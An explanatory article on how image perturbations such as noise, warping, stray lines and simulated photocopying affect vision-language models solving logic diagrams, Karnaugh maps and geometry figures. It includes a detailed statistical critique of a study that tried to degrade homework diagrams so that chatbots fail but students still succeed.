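# How image perturbations affect vision-language models on circuit diagrams and geometry

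## The tasks, the image changes and the scores

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all work this way, so a user can attach a picture of a circuit diagram or geometry figure and ask for the solution. These pictures are usually imperfect because paper creases, scanners tilt the page, and phones add blur and compression. A *perturbation* is any change to an image that doesn't alter the correct answer or a person's ability to find it. Researchers measure how much such changes reduce a model's accuracy.

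Diagrams leave less room for misreading than photographs do. A photograph of a dog contains many cues that it shows a dog, and most of them survive a bad photocopy, but a single misread wire turns a circuit into a different one. Some teachers hope to blur or bend homework diagrams so that students can still solve them but chatbots cannot. Burger, Trotter and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Evaluating the Semantic-to-Geometric Gap in Adversarial Defenses Against Vision-Language Model-Based Plagiarism*.

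### From pixels to an answer

A typical VLM has three parts: a visual encoder, a connector and a language model (*Reading Images Like Texts*, 2025). The encoder first cuts the image into small square patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, could classify photographs very well from only a sequence of patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In a step called attention, the vectors exchange information, so each one ends up with some information about its patch's surroundings as well as the patch itself. The connector converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the image vectors and the question's vectors as one sequence, with the image first, and writes its answer.

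*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides images into coarse patches. An image of 896 × 896 pixels becomes a grid of 64 × 64 patches, or 4,096 vectors. The model then averages neighbouring vectors, which reduces the grid to 16 × 16 and leaves 256 vectors ("visual tokens") for the language model. Each token covers a square 56 pixels wide. If a five-column table fills a quarter of the image's width, its columns are about 45 pixels wide, so a single token mixes ink from neighbouring columns.

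Qwen3-VL merges every 2 × 2 block of vectors into one token, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Some models first split a large image into tiles, often 448 pixels wide, and encode each tile separately. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) notes that patches in different tiles then cannot exchange information inside the encoder, so only the language model can connect a wire that runs from one tile into the next. Anthropic's *Vision* guide gives a patch size of 28 × 28 pixels for Claude, so an image of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels takes 1,296 tokens. OpenAI uses patches of 32 × 32 pixels for many of its models, including GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 use 1,120 tokens per image by default, with settings from 280 to 2,240, according to Google's *Media resolution* guide.

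The language model doesn't receive a list of wires or a table of cells, so it has to work out positions from numerical codes that the system attaches to the vectors. Qwen3-VL, for example, stretches its encoder's position codes to fit the size of the image and gives the language model separate codes for height and width. Many systems also shrink large images before the encoder starts, so even a "clean" image may have been mildly resampled. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* guide gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 1,075 × 1,520 pixels, which Claude's standard tier reduces to 924 × 1,307.

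Anthropic warns that Claude's localisation is approximate and that Claude may make errors on rotated or low-quality images. OpenAI lists rotation, small text and the difference between solid and dashed lines as weak points of its models, and says they also struggle with precise localisation, "such as identifying chess positions". Reading a chess position resembles one of the two tasks below, because a chessboard is a grid on which the meaning of a piece depends on its square.

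### Following wires and reading cells

The first task is *connection tracing*, which means following a diagram's lines to work out which parts they join. Logic diagrams are the standard example. They show how simple components called gates combine signals that are either 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. In formulas, & stands for AND, | for OR and ~ for NOT.

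Take a diagram with three inputs, A, B and C, and three gates. Wires run from A and B into an AND gate, whose output is therefore A & B. A wire runs from C into a NOT gate, which outputs ~C. Both outputs feed an OR gate, so the whole diagram computes

F = (A & B) | ~C.

The formula depends only on the type of each gate and how the inputs and gates are connected. Bending, tilting or stretching the wire from the AND gate to the OR gate doesn't change the formula, as long as the wire doesn't break or touch another. Tracing errors can occur at crossings and gaps. If a reader confuses the wires from B and C where they cross, the result is (A & C) | ~B. A reader can also mistake one gate symbol for another, so a wrong answer on a logic diagram does not prove that the reader traced the wires incorrectly.

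*Coordinate reading* means working out what a mark stands for from its exact position on a grid or axes. Karnaugh maps require it. A Karnaugh map is a grid of 0s and 1s from which an engineer can read the simplest formula for a logic function. With four inputs there are 16 combinations, and each has its own cell:

| AB \ CD | 00 | 01 | 11 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **00** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **01** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
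| **11** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **10** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The labels run 00, 01, 11, 10 rather than in counting order, so that only one input changes between neighbouring cells. The same holds across the edges: the leftmost column counts as a neighbour of the rightmost, and the top row as a neighbour of the bottom. To simplify, one looks for rectangles of 1s whose size is a power of two, as large as possible, and keeps only the inputs that stay constant within each. The four corners above form one such group. Inside it A takes both values and so does C, while B and D are always 0. The answer is

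~B & ~D.

Now let a reader place the bottom-right 1 one column too far to the left, under CD = 11. The group of four falls apart. The two top corners still pair up, which gives ~A & ~B & ~D. The two left corners give ~B & ~C & ~D. The displaced 1 has no neighbour at all and needs a term of its own. The formula is now

(~A & ~B & ~D) | (~B & ~C & ~D) | (A & ~B & C & D).

One misplaced digit has turned a two-symbol formula into a ten-symbol one. The two formulas agree on 14 of the 16 input combinations, but a marker who checks for equivalence marks the second wrong.

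A smooth warp of the whole picture moves the digits and the cell borders together, so a person looking at a slightly crumpled copy of this map would almost certainly not make the mistake. Such a warp cannot shift binary values across cell boundaries, although Burger and colleagues write that minor warping can. It can change how far a cell is from the edge of the image, so that this distance no longer reliably indicates the cell's column. A reader who relies on rough position may then pick the wrong column, while one who follows the borders is unaffected. The usual contrast between the two tasks is thus partly a contrast between ways of reading, and finding out which way a given model uses requires testing.

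### Photometric and spatial changes

A *photometric* change alters brightness, colour, noise or compression and leaves every shape in place. A *spatial* change moves, bends, rotates or resamples the shapes. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, a large test suite, publish the settings for all their image changes, and these give an idea of the usual range:

| Change | Class | Mild | Medium | Strong |
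|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (Gaussian) noise, standard deviation on a scale of 0 to 1 | photometric | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Black and white specks, share of pixels | photometric | 1% | 4% | 8% |
| Darkening, brightness multiplied by | photometric | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality setting | photometric | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Rotation | spatial | 5° | 15° | 30° |
| Shear (slanting the image) | spatial | 5° | 15° | 25° |
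| Elastic distortion, strength | spatial | 30 | 80 | 180 |
| Downsampling, scale factor | spatial | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The labels "mild" and "strong" describe how the picture looks to a person, and the rows are not comparable with each other. The map above has five square columns, including the label column. If the map is rotated by 5°, someone who starts at a row's label and moves straight across the page, without following the tilt, is off by about a third of a row at the last column. At 15°, the error is slightly more than one row. Rotating a logic diagram by the same amount changes none of its connections.

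Blur is on the border between photometric and spatial changes. Gaussian blur softens edges but doesn't move them, so it is photometric. "Glass blur", which imitates frosted glass, rearranges pixels locally. Saxena and colleagues call it spatial in their discussion but leave it out when they count spatial failures, so the size of the spatial class depends somewhat on whether it is included. Realistic damage also tends to mix the classes. A simulated photocopy may combine changed contrast, noise and compression with a slight tilt.

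A change to an image counts as a perturbation only if the correct answer stays the same. A stray line across the text of a question is harmless, but one across a circuit may look like a wire and change the answer, so Burger and colleagues kept their random lines off the figures.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the model for graded tests of this sort. It is built from the photographs of ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption from four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital) at five levels of severity, making 75 versions in all, and asked developers not to train on them. The fixed set prevented developers from picking the corruptions that suited their own systems. Later suites for VLMs reused noise, blur, elastic distortion,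 pixelation and JPEG compression, which, unlike snow and fog, have counterparts on an exam sheet.

ImageNet-C also showed early on that newer networks scored better on corrupted images mainly because they scored better on all images. AlexNet, an older network, misclassified 43.5% of the clean photographs, while the newer ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9%. On the corrupted photographs, ResNet-50 made about 77% as many errors as AlexNet, on the benchmark's average. But when Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how much each network's accuracy dropped from its own clean level, they found hardly any progress from AlexNet to the ResNets.

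### Fixed recipes and searched-for changes

All the changes so far are *heuristic* perturbations, which follow a fixed recipe that doesn't depend on the model, such as "rotate by 5°" or "turn 4% of the pixels black or white". An *optimised* perturbation comes from a search for the pixel changes that most mislead a particular model. The classic method computes whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would increase the model's error, then shifts all the pixels slightly in that direction at once. These shifts can be too small for a person to notice.

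Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the difference as one between average and minimum performance. Tests with fixed recipes estimate how often a model is right on average across the corruptions it may meet, while optimised attacks estimate how often it is right under the worst change within a small size limit. A model can do well on average and still fail badly in the worst case, so a good score on noise and rotation is no evidence of safety against a determined attacker.

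Computing those pixel-by-pixel directions requires the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Students mostly use closed models, and only the companies behind them have the weights. Burger and colleagues therefore conclude that such attacks are impossible for educators, and add that the computation would be too demanding for a system that serves many assignments. Their own recipes take a fraction of a second per image on a modest desktop computer. Their conclusion is correct for attacks that need the weights, but not for all optimised perturbations. Someone without the weights can query the closed model repeatedly and keep whatever changes make it fail, or optimise against an open model and hope that the result also works on the closed one. Both routes take more effort than a fixed recipe, and the second may not work, so a fixed recipe is the realistic choice for a teacher with thirty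 diagrams and an afternoon.

### Ten invented items

Suppose a model answers ten diagram questions. It gets three runs per question on the clean image, three on the perturbed image and three with no image. The entries below are invented and give the number of correct runs out of three.

| Item | Clean image | Perturbed image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
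| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under a *majority vote*, an item counts as correct if at least two of its three runs are correct. Under *strict consistency*, all three must be correct. *Clean accuracy* is the share of questions answered correctly on the unchanged images, which here is 80% by majority vote (items 1 to 8) and 60% by strict consistency (items 1 to 6). The *drop* is clean accuracy minus accuracy on the perturbed images, in percentage points, and the *relative drop* is the drop divided by clean accuracy.

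| Rule | Clean | Perturbed | Drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 25% |
| Strict consistency | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 50% |

The same thirty pairs of runs thus support both "the model lost a quarter of its accuracy" and "the model lost half". Strict consistency drops more because one wrong answer in three runs fails an item. If each run were correct with probability p, independently of the others, an item would pass the strict rule with probability p³ and the majority rule with probability 3p² − 2p³. If p fell from 0.9 to 0.8, the strict score would drop by about 22 points and the majority score by less than 8. Runs on the same picture are not independent, but the direction of the effect is the same. Comparing two studies therefore requires checking which rule each of them used.

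A drop in score is also a net figure that can combine losses and gains. By majority vote, the model goes from right on the clean image to wrong on the perturbed one for items 6, 7 and 8, and from wrong to right for item 9, which is called a *positive shift*. The net loss is two items, or 20 points. With so few items, this is weak evidence that the perturbation lowers accuracy. If the perturbation had no effect and each of the four changed items was equally likely to go either way, three or more would still be losses about 31% of the time.

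The clean baseline is needed because a score on perturbed images doesn't show how much accuracy the perturbation removed. A model that scores 60% on perturbed images may have fallen from 80%, or it may have scored 60% on clean images too. Some errors are unrelated to image quality. For example, a model that sees every digit of a Karnaugh map but assumes that the labels run in counting order will fail even on a clean scan. A model that already fails on clean images also has little accuracy left to lose (a *floor effect*), so the lack of a drop doesn't show that it is robust.

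Repeated runs help separate the effect of a perturbation from chance. The model answered item 7 correctly in two of three runs on the clean image. If that is its true rate, two single runs on the same clean image would give a right answer and then a wrong one in two cases out of nine. Had the second image been perturbed, a tester could have wrongly blamed the perturbation. Three runs reduce this problem but don't remove it. They also don't account for chance in the perturbation itself, since one random pattern of specks may cover a crucial digit and the next may miss it. Accounting for that requires several random versions of each image. Saxena and colleagues use a single version per image and severity level.

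The runs without an image measure the *language prior*, which is what a model can guess from the question text alone. In the example, the language prior is 20% by majority vote (items 1 and 5). The picture therefore contributes 60 of the 80 points of clean accuracy, which Saxena and colleagues call visual gain. The perturbation lowers accuracy by 20 points, a third of the visual gain, and they call this ratio relative corruption error. The model still answers item 1 correctly after the perturbation, but it also does so without the image, so item 1 is no evidence that the model can read a damaged diagram. Guessing helps most on multiple-choice questions, where a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. A formula in four variables is much harder to guess because there are 65,536 possible functions. However, exercises do not sample these functions evenly, and a model could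 name the four-corner map without seeing it because it is a textbook favourite.

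## An experiment on circuits, logic diagrams and Karnaugh maps

Burger and colleagues tested both connection tracing and coordinate reading, using models that students can get free or cheaply. In Phase 1 they gave seven circuit problems to chatbots by hand. In Phase 2 an automated pipeline sent 80 logic diagrams and 30 Karnaugh maps to four models and marked the answers. Their paper appeared in September 2026, but Burger, Carlisle and colleagues had a working paper on the same idea, *Seeing Is Deceiving*, by August 2025. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

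### The recipes

The experiment combines four recipes: warping, pixel noise, lines and "photocopy". The warping is affine, which means that it moves every point (x, y) of the picture to

x′ = ax + by + e, y′ = cx + dy + f,

with the same six numbers a to f throughout. An affine warp can tilt, stretch, slant or shift a picture. Straight lines stay straight, parallel lines stay parallel, and two wires that did not touch before still do not touch.

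Pixel noise changes individual pixels at random. The lines recipe draws random strokes over the image. The photocopy recipe imitates a poor office copy by damaging the image in seven successive stages. The result generally looks less disturbed to a person than an image with noise, lines and warping combined.

Phase 1 used three packages: noise, lines and warping together; the photocopy alone; and all four recipes at once. The researchers applied each package to the question text, the figure or both, producing nine damaged versions of every problem. They gave these and the clean originals to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 through the models' ordinary web pages and collected 280 answers.

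### Seven circuit problems

The table adds up the correct answers for each package. Each model answered 7 clean problems and 21 damaged versions per package.

| Model | Clean (of 7) | Noise, lines, warping (of 21) | Photocopy (of 21) | All four (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 | 17 | 9 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 17 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 16 | 14 | 15 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 14 | 16 | 12 |
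| All models | 75% | 76% | 69% | 68% |

Across all 252 damaged versions, accuracy was 71%, only four points below accuracy on the originals. (Two of the published totals for Flash are one higher than the sum of their individual marks. Using the individual marks, accuracy was 70%.) The effect varied widely between models. Claude got much worse, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4 scored higher on the damaged versions than on the originals.

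Much of this movement is probably chance, because the researchers ran each clean problem only once per model. The four models gave seven wrong answers on the clean problems. For each wrong answer, the same model also tried nine damaged versions of the problem, and 20 of these 63 attempts (32%) succeeded. This is more likely because a chatbot's answers vary between attempts than because noise or a bad photocopy helped. A second attempt at the clean image would probably also have succeeded fairly often.

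The same variation must turn some right answers into wrong ones. If damage had no effect, the clean and damaged versions would be two attempts at the same problem. A model would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so twenty gains would come with about twenty losses. The published totals imply 30 losses, so chance could account for roughly two thirds of the losses seemingly caused by the damage. Burger and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the gains to the perturbations because the web interfaces' answers vary randomly, but the same doubt applies to the losses.

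About half of all the changes come from problem 5. Claude and Flash solved the clean version but failed 16 of their 18 damaged versions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4 failed the clean version but solved 10 of 18. Flash failed all nine of its damaged versions, including those where only the text was damaged. Perhaps any kind of damage makes Flash fail on this problem, or its one success on the clean image may have been luck. A few more runs on the clean image would have helped considerably in deciding between these explanations.

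This also weakens two of the paper's more surprising findings. The first is that the photocopy looks milder than noise, lines and warping but did more harm. Burger and colleagues report that it turned 15 right answers wrong (their table shows 14), against 7 for noise, lines and warping. All 14 losses came from Claude and Flash. Even if every attempt were independent, a gap at least as wide as 14 to 7 would arise by chance about 15% of the time, and attempts at the same problem are not independent. The second finding is that adding the other three recipes seemed to make the photocopy less harmful, since the full package produced fewer losses. But when wrong answers that became right are also counted, the totals are nearly the same, with 58 correct answers on photocopied versions and 57 on versions with all four recipes.

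The models did worse when the figure was damaged than when only the text was. Of the 84 versions in each condition, they solved 64 with damaged text, 57 with damaged figures and 58 with both. At their success rate on clean versions they would have solved 63, so damaging only the text did no net harm. Burger and colleagues suggest that noise in the text may put a model into an "error-correction" state in which it works harder, which would explain why damaging both sometimes did less harm than damaging the figure alone. However, the totals for these two conditions differ by one answer.

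### Eighty diagrams and thirty maps

In Phase 2, the researchers ran each image three times to address the problem of randomness. They switched to logic diagrams and Karnaugh maps because a computer can generate these with their solutions, whereas every new resistor circuit would have needed checking by hand. They compared clean images with images altered with all four recipes.

A program marked the answers by symbolic equivalence, checking whether the model's formula and the stored solution describe the same logic function. For example, A & B passes if the stored solution is B & A. This test alone does not require the shortest formula, so a model can pass without grouping the 1s on the map, by writing one long term for each 1. The map task may therefore mostly test whether a model can read each digit and assign it to the right row and column.

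The published results below are percentages, with the score on clean images before each arrow and the score on perturbed images after it. "Any" is the share of items answered correctly in at least one of three runs.

| Model | Task | Any | Majority | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | diagrams | 100 → 82.5 | 97.5 → 76.2 | 92.5 → 71.2 |
| | maps | 100 → 100 | 90.0 → 100 | 90.0 → 70.0 |
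| Gemini 2.5 Flash | diagrams | 96.2 → 76.2 | 96.2 → 70.0 | 95.0 → 67.5 |
| | maps | 86.7 → 86.7 | 80.0 → 66.7 | 73.3 → 53.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | diagrams | 17.5 → 7.5 | 15.0 → 6.2 | 12.5 → 5.0 |
| | maps | 26.7 → 13.3 | 16.7 → 6.7 | 10.0 → 3.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | diagrams | 10.0 → 5.0 | 8.8 → 3.8 | 6.2 → 2.5 |
| | maps | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Only the two Gemini models did well enough on clean images for the drops to mean much. Claude 4.5 Haiku fell from five solved maps to two by majority vote, and GPT-4o-mini solved no map in any run, clean or perturbed. Burger and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini may flatten the grid into one long sequence of digits. Flattening alone would not explain a score of zero, because a sequence read row by row still contains the whole map if the reader knows the row length. Misread digits, labels in the wrong order or faulty algebra would produce the same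 score.

### The perfect score on damaged maps

Gemini 2.5 Pro's majority-vote score rose from 90% to 100% when the maps were damaged. Burger and colleagues call this a possible case of "paradoxical improvement", in which a model does better on an input that looks worse to a person.

The rise amounts to three maps, from 27 to 30. With so few items, the textbook margin of error breaks down. That formula puts the uncertainty of a score p on n items at

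p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

which for 30 out of 30 gives 100% plus or minus nothing. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed with simulated tests that the formula usually understates the uncertainty of small benchmarks. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that still works near 0% and 100%. For a perfect score, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is n/(n + 3.84), or 89% for 30 maps. The intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro by majority vote are:

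| Items | Clean | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 logic diagrams | 91–99% | 66–84% |
| 30 Karnaugh maps | 74–97% | 89–100% |

The intervals for the Karnaugh maps overlap, but those for the diagrams do not. There are 30 maps and 80 diagrams, so at equal accuracy the score on the maps is about 1.6 times as uncertain. Each map counts for 3.3 percentage points of its score, and each diagram for 1.25.

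The same maps appear clean and perturbed, so a paired test suits them better than a comparison of intervals. The usual choice is McNemar's exact test. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains that it uses only the items on which the two conditions disagree and calculates the probability that a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. Here three maps changed, all from wrong to right, so p is the probability that three tosses all land the same way, 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. At least six maps would have to change, all in one direction, to bring p below the customary 0.05. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only three clean maps wrong, so the experiment could not have shown a significant improvement.

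An item with one correct run counts towards "any", one with two also counts towards "majority", and one with three also counts towards "strict", so adding the three columns, as numbers of items, gives the total number of correct runs. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on maps, this total fell from 84 of 90 on clean maps to 81 of 90 on perturbed ones. The six errors on clean maps fell two each on three maps, which the majority vote counts as wrong. The nine errors on perturbed maps fell one each on nine maps, which the majority vote counts as correct. If nine errors fall at random among 90 runs, there is about a 40% chance that no two are on the same map.

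Strict consistency, which counts each of those nine maps as a failure, fell from 27 maps to 21. The evidence for this drop is also weak. The p-value is between 0.03 and 0.15, depending on how many maps gained strict consistency and how many lost it, which the published percentages don't show. Burger and colleagues write that the fall "confirms" some effect of the perturbations, which is too strong a claim for a net change of six maps.

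Runs on the same image could differ even though the researchers set the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. At 0 it should always choose the most probable one, but hosted models still vary. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeatedly sent GPT-4o-mini the same text prompts at temperature 0. The number of distinct answers was about 24% of the number of runs, although many may have differed only in wording. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, cites evidence that such variation changes accuracy by a few points, especially for reasoning models, because an early difference can grow over a long chain of reasoning.

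Phase 2 also gives a direct estimate of how often a second attempt succeeds without any perturbation. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 14 wrong answers on clean diagrams and maps. Counted for each wrong answer, the other two runs on the same clean image were correct 64% of the time. In Phase 1, the model solved 50% of the damaged versions of problems it had failed. For Flash, the rates were 18% for repeated runs on clean images and 33% for damaged versions. The two phases used different problems and settings, so the comparison is rough, but repetition alone seems able to produce "positive perturbations" on the scale that the researchers observed.

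The alternative explanation is stochastic resonance, an effect from physics in which moderate noise helps a system respond to a signal that is otherwise too weak, for example by occasionally lifting the signal over a detection threshold. Too much noise obscures the signal again. Burger and colleagues cite *Emergence of a stochastic resonance in machine learning* (Zhai, Kong and Lai, 2022), which found a similar effect in reservoir computers, a type of neural network used in that study to predict chaotic systems. The predictions were best at a particular noise level and worse on either side of it.

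Zhai and colleagues added noise to the training data and tuned its strength together with five other settings, so the network could learn to tolerate small fluctuations. In the Karnaugh-map experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the noisy maps after its training was finished. The earlier study's evidence for resonance was that accuracy rose and then fell as the noise increased. Phase 2 tested only one level of damage, and fewer runs were correct at that level. Noise may help a model on some images, but the 30 maps provide no good evidence that it does.

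### Are wires easier than grids?

Burger and colleagues conjecture that sufficiently capable models are inherently more resilient to noise when they trace wires than when they read grids. As support they point to Gemini's strong majority score under heavy damage. If this were right, a spatial perturbation should do more harm to a Karnaugh map than to a logic diagram. Their own table points the other way. The drops, in percentage points, are:

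| Model | Measure | Logic diagrams | Karnaugh maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | correct runs | 20.0 | 3.3 |
| | majority vote | 21.2 | −10.0 (a rise) |
| | strict consistency | 21.2 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | correct runs | 24.6 | 11.1 |
| | majority vote | 26.2 | 13.3 |
| | strict consistency | 27.5 | 20.0 |

The drop is larger on diagrams in every row, though for Gemini 2.5 Pro under strict consistency the two are practically the same.

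The conjecture probably arose from confusing a high score with a small drop. On perturbed images, Flash scored slightly higher on diagrams (70.0%) than on maps (66.7%) by majority vote. But its scores on the original images were 96.2% on diagrams and 80.0% on maps, so perturbation reduced its advantage on diagrams from 16 points to 3. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, even the score on perturbed images was higher on maps (100%) than on diagrams (76.2%) by majority vote.

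A model with a higher clean score has more to lose, so comparing percentage drops may be misleading. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-classification dataset, deals with a similar problem, test sets that differ in difficulty, by comparing odds (right answers divided by wrong ones) instead of percentages. By this measure, performance still fell more on diagrams than on maps. For Flash by majority vote, the odds fell from 77:3 to 56:24 on diagrams, a factor of 11, and from 24:6 to 20:10 on maps, a factor of 2. Under strict consistency the factors are about 9 and 2.4, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro they are 5.0 and 3.9.

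The reverse conjecture is less certain. The drops on diagrams are well established. By majority vote, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 78 correct diagrams to 61 and Flash from 77 to 56, with p below 0.001 for both regardless of which items changed. The contrast with maps is also fairly strong for Gemini 2.5 Pro by majority vote. It lost at least 17 of the 78 diagrams it had solved and none of the 27 maps. Fisher's exact test, which compares two such proportions, gives p of about 0.005. But that result depends on the majority rule, under which none of the nine errors on the perturbed maps happened to count. For Flash, the drops on diagrams and maps differ by 13 points, and the margin of error is at least 15 points even under the most favourable assumption about which items changed.

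A clearer difference between the tasks appears when the items are sorted by how consistently the models solved them. The numbers follow from the published percentages:

| Model and task | Images | All three runs right | Mixed | All three runs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, 80 diagrams | clean | 74 | 6 | 0 |
| | perturbed | 57 | 9 | 14 |
| Flash, 80 diagrams | clean | 76 | 1 | 3 |
| | perturbed | 54 | 7 | 19 |
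| Pro, 30 maps | clean | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| | perturbed | 21 | 9 | 0 |
| Flash, 30 maps | clean | 22 | 4 | 4 |
| | perturbed | 16 | 10 | 4 |

Perturbing the Karnaugh maps made the models less reliable but did not change the number of maps they never solved. Perturbing the diagrams caused 14 new complete failures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 for Flash. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors had been spread randomly across the perturbed diagrams, it would have failed three times on only about one diagram, so the failures seem to come from something in particular images.

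One possible explanation for much of the gap between the logic diagram and Karnaugh map tasks is that random lines crossed the logic diagrams. In Phase 1 the researchers kept random lines off the figures. The Phase 2 perturbations again include lines, and the figure takes up almost all of a logic diagram image. If a stray line there looks like a wire, the stored solution no longer matches the image, and a model that read the image correctly would be marked wrong all three times. A stray line on a Karnaugh map rarely does comparable harm, because the digits stay legible and the cells keep their order.

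Suppose lines changed the correct answers to ten of the 17 diagrams by which Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell. Those ten would not count as perturbed images under the definition used here. Without them, the model's accuracy would fall from 68 of 70 to 61 of 70, a drop of 10 points instead of 21. It would help to know whether both Gemini models failed on the same diagrams, and whether people who see only the damaged versions reach the stored solutions. Shared failures could also have a more ordinary cause, such as noise covering the small circle that distinguishes a NAND gate from an AND gate.

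It is also uncertain how much wire tracing the logic diagrams require. Berman and Deng (2025), in *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, isolated this skill with clean, computer-generated pictures in which wires connected numbered ports on a central board to four to ten components. The model had to name the component at the end of one wire. It could do this by matching the colours at the two ends if each wire had its own colour, but had to follow the line if all the wires were the same colour. The best model on the single-colour version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 27%, compared with about 14% for guessing. A person scored 99.5% on the standard version, which used five colours.

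The same model solved 97.5% of the clean logic diagrams. The tests differ in many ways, so the gap does not prove that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the logic diagrams without tracing wires. But such diagrams usually have inputs on one side, the output on the other and gates close to the parts that feed them, so a reader can often guess a connection from position alone. Berman and Deng found signs of this shortcut, since the strongest predictor of success was the straight-line distance between port and component. In the single-colour version, each extra crossing on the wire also cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's odds of a correct answer by about 40%. If a model relies on position in logic diagrams too, warping could hurt it there for the same reason as on a grid, and the conjectured contrast between "topological" and "geometric" tasks would not describe what the model does.

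### Combined damage and legibility

Every perturbed image in Phase 2 went through the whole suite, so the results cannot show whether warping, noise, lines or the photocopy caused the drops. They also don't isolate the effect of spatial changes, although Burger and colleagues describe the weaker models as more vulnerable to "spatial perturbation". The researchers chose the full suite to get an upper bound and because separate tests would have used many millions of tokens. Testing each of the four recipes alone on the two Gemini models would take 2,640 runs, the same number as Phase 2 itself. Testing the suite without the lines would take 660 runs and would address the most serious doubt about the diagrams.

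The researchers judged the legibility of the damaged images themselves and did not measure how well students solved them. In preliminary tests, some models could solve circuit problems too degraded for a person to read. A model's success therefore does not show that an image is legible, and its failure is informative only if people can still solve the problem. A teacher who wants to protect an exam would also need to know how much the damage lowers students' scores on the same 110 images.

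A direct test of the conjecture would show the same logic function as a diagram and as a Karnaugh map, and apply one recipe at a time at several strengths. Every image, clean or damaged, would need repeated runs, and every recipe would need several random versions. Even then, the diagram and the map would differ in their symbols, the amount of ink and the reasoning they require. Geometry figures allow tighter control, because an experimenter can rotate or shift a single shape and leave the rest of the problem unchanged.

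## Controlled changes to geometry figures and simple shapes

In 2024, leading models still made mistakes about pictures that contained only a few lines or circles. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude on seven simple visual tasks. The models averaged 58%, compared with 24% for guessing. They scored 57% when counting how often two lines crossed and 87% when judging whether two circles overlapped or touched. On two tasks that resemble reading Karnaugh maps and circuits, they scored 47% when counting the rows and columns of a grid and 49% when counting the coloured routes between two stations on a simplified subway map.

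The researchers also varied the distance between the circles in small steps. GPT-4o was right 98% of the time when the circles overlapped by a quarter of their diameter, and 96% when they were half a diameter apart. With a gap of 5% of the diameter, it was right only 18% of the time, usually reporting contact that wasn't there. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suspect this is because the encoder processes the image before the model considers the question, so the encoder cannot use the question to focus on the gap.

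Newer models do much better on comparable questions. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (Chung, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathLens, a geometry benchmark with about 6,500 two-option questions on single facts in a figure, such as which three points lie on one line. GPT-4o scored between 60% and 95% on the ten types of fact, and OpenAI's later o3 scored between 93% and 100%. Small errors still add up. If a problem requires seven facts and a model reads each correctly 95% of the time, independently, it gets all seven right only 70% of the time. Progress has also been uneven, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same generation as o3, still did badly on Berman and Deng's single-colour wires.

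*DynaMath* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) contains 501 seed problems written as small programs, each of which generated ten variants, for 5,010 in all. A variant might shift the graph of a function or change the numbers in a figure. The share of seed problems that models solved in all ten variants was far below their average accuracy. Some of that gap comes from requiring ten correct answers, because a model that solves each variant independently with probability 0.9 would solve all ten for only about 35% of the seeds.

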